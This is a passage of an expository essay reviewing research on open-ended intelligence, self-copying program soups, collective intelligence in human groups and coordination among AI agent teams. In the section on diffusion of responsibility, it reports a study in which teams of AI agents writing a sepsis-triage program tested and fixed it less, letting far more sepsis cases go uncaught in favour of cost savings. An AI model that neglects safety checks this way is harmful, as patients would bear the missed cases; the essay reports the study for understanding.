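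*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) shows how such an observer can work in practice. One program creates something, a second trains on it briefly, and the first program's reward is how much the second's error falls. Pure noise should earn little reward, because the second program can't learn much from it. This kind of observer might suit a test of invention such as the planned ARC-AGI-4.

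This reply seems right but incomplete. A medicine can be objectively safe for adults and objectively dangerous for infants. But two researchers who choose different observers may rank two systems in opposite orders, and the definition doesn't determine which ranking to use. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want AI to produce things people value. That is a good practical reason, but the choice makes the measure depend on human abilities.

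They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI. But such an observer would eventually predict almost all the output of a program that runs without randomness or outside input, and so would find little novelty in it. This is because, as Hegelich and colleagues describe, a closed system with fixed rules produces hardly any new information. People find such programs surprising because they can't calculate what the programs will do.

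### The time allowed

Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty may keep learning for years but will eventually start to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find a later article on calculus harder, so having read more articles no longer helps. At that point, Wikipedia stops being open-ended for this reader.

Hughes and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended forever from those that are open-ended up to some time limit. They classify AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, as open-ended with a limit of about one month, because it kept gaining new abilities for that long before novelty levelled off.

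The time limit makes the definition much easier to apply, because no experiment can show that something more surprising will always come later. An observer who had watched AdA for two weeks could not have known how much longer the novelty would last. The learnability condition is strict, since a single unhelpful artifact would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, which requires only that extra history be unlikely to increase the observer's error.

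The definition applies to systems of any size, but it works less well when a system's abilities far exceed the observer's. If a system's discoveries become too difficult for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for those people, even if it is still making progress. Hughes and colleagues accept this and argue that we should want systems whose work people can follow.

### Novelty without improvement

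*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) objects that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything.

A random walk illustrates this point. Suppose a person steps left or right after each coin toss, and an observer predicts the person's position. The best guess is the last position seen, and its expected squared error equals the number of steps since then. Once the observer has seen 10 steps, the error is 5 for step 15 and 10 for step 20, so later positions are harder to predict. After 12 steps, the error for step 15 has fallen to 3, so a longer history helps. Both conditions hold forever, even though the person is only drifting.

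Hughes and colleagues mention that it may be useful to subtract an estimate of unavoidable randomness from the error, which would exclude the random walk. But biological evolution, which helped inspire their definition, also depends on random mutations, and too strict a correction might exclude it as well.

Zhu and Van Roy instead define open-endedness by how much information an agent needs to earn its rewards. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward is the smallest amount of information about the environment that would let an agent earn that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. For example, identifying the best of eight slot machines never takes more than 3 bits, so that environment isn't open-ended, however much the best machine pays.

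Their open-ended example is like an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and only about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. An agent that knew the amounts for the first 100 switches could expect a reward of about 8, and one that knew the first 200 could expect about 17. An agent can always raise its expected reward by learning about more switches. Thompson sampling, the method that helped Leike and colleagues' players adapt to each other, fails here. Under any hypothesis it picks, infinitely many untried switches look good, so it would try to turn them all on.

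This definition measures improvement directly, but it needs a reward, so someone has to decide what counts as better. Hughes and colleagues' observer works without a reward and therefore can't distinguish discoveries from learnable curiosities.

### One system is enough

The growing coordination that Weinbaum and Veitas describe requires a population of agents. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a single system can be open-ended and can also be its own observer, like someone who has a series of insights that each build on the last.

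Coordination can also grow while novelty declines. As sellers in a market settle on one price, they become better coordinated, and their prices get easier for an observer to predict.

The definition also describes only what a system produces, not how its agents form. Suppose a close-knit team and a mathematician working alone publish identical series of papers. An observer who reads only the papers must judge the two equally open-ended, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas would want to know how the team came together.

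## Experiments on coordination in programs, people and AI agents

Experiments can partly test the idea that intelligence grows through coordination. They might show that order appears among parts that have no goal, or that some groups do better than single agents at a goal someone has set. Neither result would be enough to meet Weinbaum and Veitas's definition, which also requires groups to become parts of larger groups, with levels of coordination that keep rising.

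### Programs that begin to copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters. In their programming language, ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions, such as "add one" and "copy this character over there", and the rest do nothing. In each round, or *epoch*, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and cuts it in two again. An instruction can overwrite any part of the joined string, so programs can change themselves and each other. A few characters also mutate at random. No step scores the programs or selects the better ones.

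Programs that copy themselves onto their partners took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, and in about 50 per cent of runs without mutations. Very few of these takeovers came from a self-copying program that was present by chance at the start, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs. That count may miss some such programs, since even a hand-written one planted at the start took over in only 22 per cent of runs of that length. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 14 runs in 1,000.

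Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detect a takeover by subtracting the soup's compressed size, in bits per character, from the entropy of its characters. A random sequence of four equally common letters has 2 bits of entropy per letter and takes 2 bits per letter to store, so it scores 0. The sequence ABCDABCD… has the same mix of letters but compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 2. The score jumps when one program fills the soup with copies of itself. These copies create order, but Weinbaum and Veitas would call them redundant, not well coordinated.

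Another experiment came closer to what they mean. In it, 16-byte programs using the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, were placed on a grid where only neighbours could interact. The first successful copiers formed an "ecosystem" of several coexisting variants. Programs using a more efficient copying instruction later replaced them.

Self-copying programs don't appear in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the soup stayed almost completely random even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. But they also found no self-copying programs in a variant of SUBLEQ where 25 bytes are enough to write one.

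Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't measure when growth stops, and they leave open how much complexity such systems can produce. Some of their programs settled down. On one long string of code, the self-copying programs kept changing but stayed broadly similar, and the very short ones hardly changed. With the instruction set of another processor, the Intel 8080, a repeated pair of bytes always seemed to take over. These pairs copied themselves very well, which may be why nothing more elaborate appeared. A program that already copies itself reliably gains little from added complexity unless competition requires it.

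### Did interaction create the copiers?

Agüera y Arcas takes a social view of intelligence. *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) defines it as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future, and adds that intelligences can develop together into a larger, symbiotic one. The standard biological example of such a merger is mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Neither partner can now live without the other. This merging of intelligences into a larger one resembles the layers that Weinbaum and Veitas describe.

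The soup seemed to support this view, because the 2024 paper concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly when programs modify themselves and each other. Two years later, Agüera y Arcas and one of the other original researchers, working with three new colleagues, revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests a single program by running it repeatedly next to random noise. They could then separate the moment when the first self-copying program appears from the moment when its descendants take over. They compared the soup with a computer that simply generates random programs:

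| Source of programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, with all characters equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with the mix of characters the soup writes just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, with instructions making up half the characters | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

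Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find self-copying programs in this system. That is fair, but the fastest random methods depended on people who knew which characters would help. The researchers also tried mutating 1 to 2 per cent of the characters at a time, roughly the rate at which interaction changes them. When all characters were equally likely, this method needed 200 to 440 million programs, 40 to 88 times as many as the soup. Interaction therefore found a useful mix of characters without help, although a person could easily find a better one.

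Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copying programs have to be built up from smaller pieces. When they stopped the soup from combining pieces that had already been combined several times, self-copying programs still appeared but didn't take over. Interaction therefore matters for spreading, as expected, because an isolated program has nothing to copy itself onto. They still believe that biological evolution makes powerful use of recombination, and say that their soup is a poor model of it. Their results remove one piece of evidence for Agüera y Arcas's wider view but don't refute it.

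### Do some groups of people have a general ability?

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group version of Spearman's *g*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers called it *c*, for collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if nobody dominated the conversation.

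Critics questioned the statistics and the interpretation. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several samples and found that a single factor poorly explained performance on the separate tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups who made little effort on any task could make the scores correlate. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new studies in which members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If so, *c* mostly reflects the intelligence of the individual members.

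Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others answered in 2021 by pooling 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This is much more evidence than the original studies had, though some of the researchers were defending their own earlier finding. As with *g*, it is unclear whether the factor is a real property of a group or only a convenient index of its scores.

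In either case, the researchers supplied the tasks, so the factor describes how well groups do at goals they are given. It also compares groups with one another, so a group could have a high *c* and still do worse than its best member working alone.

### Ten agents and one hidden number

Riedl (2025) later used a number game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether a set of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

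Suppose the target is 170 and each of ten agents guesses 20, making 200. If all ten respond to "too high" by going down 5, the total becomes 150. If all ten then go back up 5, it returns to 200, and the group can swing between the two totals forever. But if seven agents stay at 20 and three drop to 10, the total is exactly 170. The group needs its members to behave differently from one another, and people playing this game reliably solve it by settling into different roles.

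The measures of integration and operational complexity in Weinbaum and Veitas's appendices compare agents at one moment. Riedl instead asks how well the present predicts the future. One of the tests is:

S = MI(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁) − Σ MI(Xₖ,ₜ, Vₜ₊₁)

V is the gap between the group's total and the target, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share, t is the round, and MI is mutual information. S is positive if the state of the whole group predicts its next state better than the summed contributions of the separate agents do.

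For example, suppose we track only whether two coins match, and a matching pair always matches again. Knowing whether they match now gives 1 bit about the next round, while knowing either coin alone gives none, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. If ten agents all copy one coin that always lands the same way, knowing the state of the whole group gives 1 bit, and so does knowing the state of any one agent, so S = 1 − 10 = −9. Because copying lowers the score, a group can score below zero even if its members also complement each other.

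Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a character with a job, a personality and values, and the third added advice to think about what the other agents might do. After a correction for bias, the average score was above zero under all three. However, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually passed the test at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling the groups and is weak for any particular one.

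The instructions changed how the groups behaved. Agents given characters differed from one another more consistently, especially if they were also told to think about the others. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only under the third set of instructions. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets. Neither alignment nor complementary behaviour predicted success alone, but the two together did. This fits the balance that Weinbaum and Veitas describe, although the link to success is much less certain than the change in behaviour.

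Larger groups also did worse. In 7,150 preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds for 15 agents were little more than a third of those for three. Riedl wasn't trying to show that groups beat individuals. A single agent that controlled the whole total would probably do better than a group here, because it could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

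### When extra agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams of agents, using nine models on six kinds of work. Some teams had a leader, some discussed the task as equals, some did both, and in others the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

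On average, a team did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, teams with a leader raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of about 81 per cent. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, separate agents lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative decrease of about 70 per cent.

The kind of work explains much of this. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a leader can then combine what they find. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and making the wall. Teams divided this into researching the recipe, checking the supplies and making the wall, although the first two jobs took almost no effort, and they spent much of their budget on messages.

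Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is only a rough guide, since their full statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. People often use a team so that they can spend more computation on a problem, and the shared budget in this comparison deliberately removes that advantage.

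Adding agents can also make a team less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of agents that build web applications, found that the amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

### When nobody is responsible

Even a team whose members share a goal can neglect part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

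Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

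Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why the teams' programs were less safe. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, so they noticed fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders don't help in emergencies. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the safety gap. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

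Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Missing more sepsis cases usually saved money, so a lower safety score doesn't mean that the teams were worse at everything. The results show that nine copies of a model can make a very different choice from one copy, even when all of them know both goals.

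### When every agent has its own user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that don't share a goal. Each agent works for a different person, and all of them need the same limited resource. This setup is closer to the markets and settlements in accounts of open-ended intelligence. The study compares these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that works for everyone, in 77 scenarios.

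In one setting, agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for agents that could message each other and 7 per cent for agents that couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

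Messages didn't always help. In a fully booked clinic, each patient's agent had to get an urgent appointment by moving someone else's routine one. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases when they could send messages and 81.0 per cent when they couldn't. Without messages, the agents could still coordinate through the shared calendar and patient notes.

Information can also arrive too late. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order was sent this request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. A simple rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers only reran them.

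Teams can outperform the coordinator when they are given the right instructions. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator, which did not have these instructions, succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time. Separate agents can therefore coordinate well, but in these experiments they usually needed a person to work out what was going wrong and give them a rule.

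### Teams that checked enormous proofs

The most impressive teams had clear goals and a lot of structure. In October 2026, the company Axiom finished translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

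The agents started with a plan of the proof, but they did more than copy out what mathematicians had written. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for one of the main theorems had a problem, which the project avoided by taking another route.

Anthropic describes a similar project in which dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the theorems and how they depend on one another. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, calls this map a simple but key idea. An agent could look at the map, choose a theorem that still needed a proof and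 add the result for others to use.

This is stigmergy, as in Veitas's simulated market. Because the agents coordinated through the map, they had less need to update each other. Lean also rejected any proof that contained a mistake, so one agent's error couldn't spread unnoticed into the others' work. The Minecraft planners and the sepsis teams had no comparable check.

It is unclear how much teamwork contributed to either project, because no results are reported for a single agent with the same tools and total computation. Prove2Me also made the proofs faster to check and easier to search, which would have helped a single agent too. Still, both projects show that dozens of agents can coordinate well enough to finish a huge task if people choose the goal and the work divides into parts that a computer can check.

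### Have levels of coordination kept rising?

Of the three possible results, experiments have clearly shown that order can arise without a goal, since nobody told the programs in the soup to copy themselves. They have also shown that teams sometimes do better than single agents at a set goal, as in financial analysis, but do much worse on other tasks. None of these studies shows levels of coordination that keep rising.

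The Z80 programs come closest, because new kinds of self-copying program took over the grid several times. But a program that copies itself more efficiently isn't a higher-level individual made of earlier ones, the way an animal is made of cells. The coexisting variants might have been the beginning of such an individual, but the researchers didn't measure whether the variants depended on each other or acted as a unit. POET produced harder and harder courses, but each walker crossed its course alone.

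When the AI teams had a higher level, people had usually created it by appointing a manager or a safety lead. The formalization projects had many levels of theorems, most of which mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. The agents did not form groups that became members of larger groups.

Bigger teams often became less active or less successful, so larger numbers alone don't produce new levels. This is consistent with Weinbaum and Veitas's view that intelligence grows with coordination, not with the number of agents. To test their claim, an experiment would have to let agents form their own groups, then measure whether each group acts as a unit and whether those units begin to coordinate with each other. It would also have to run long enough to show whether this happens more than once.
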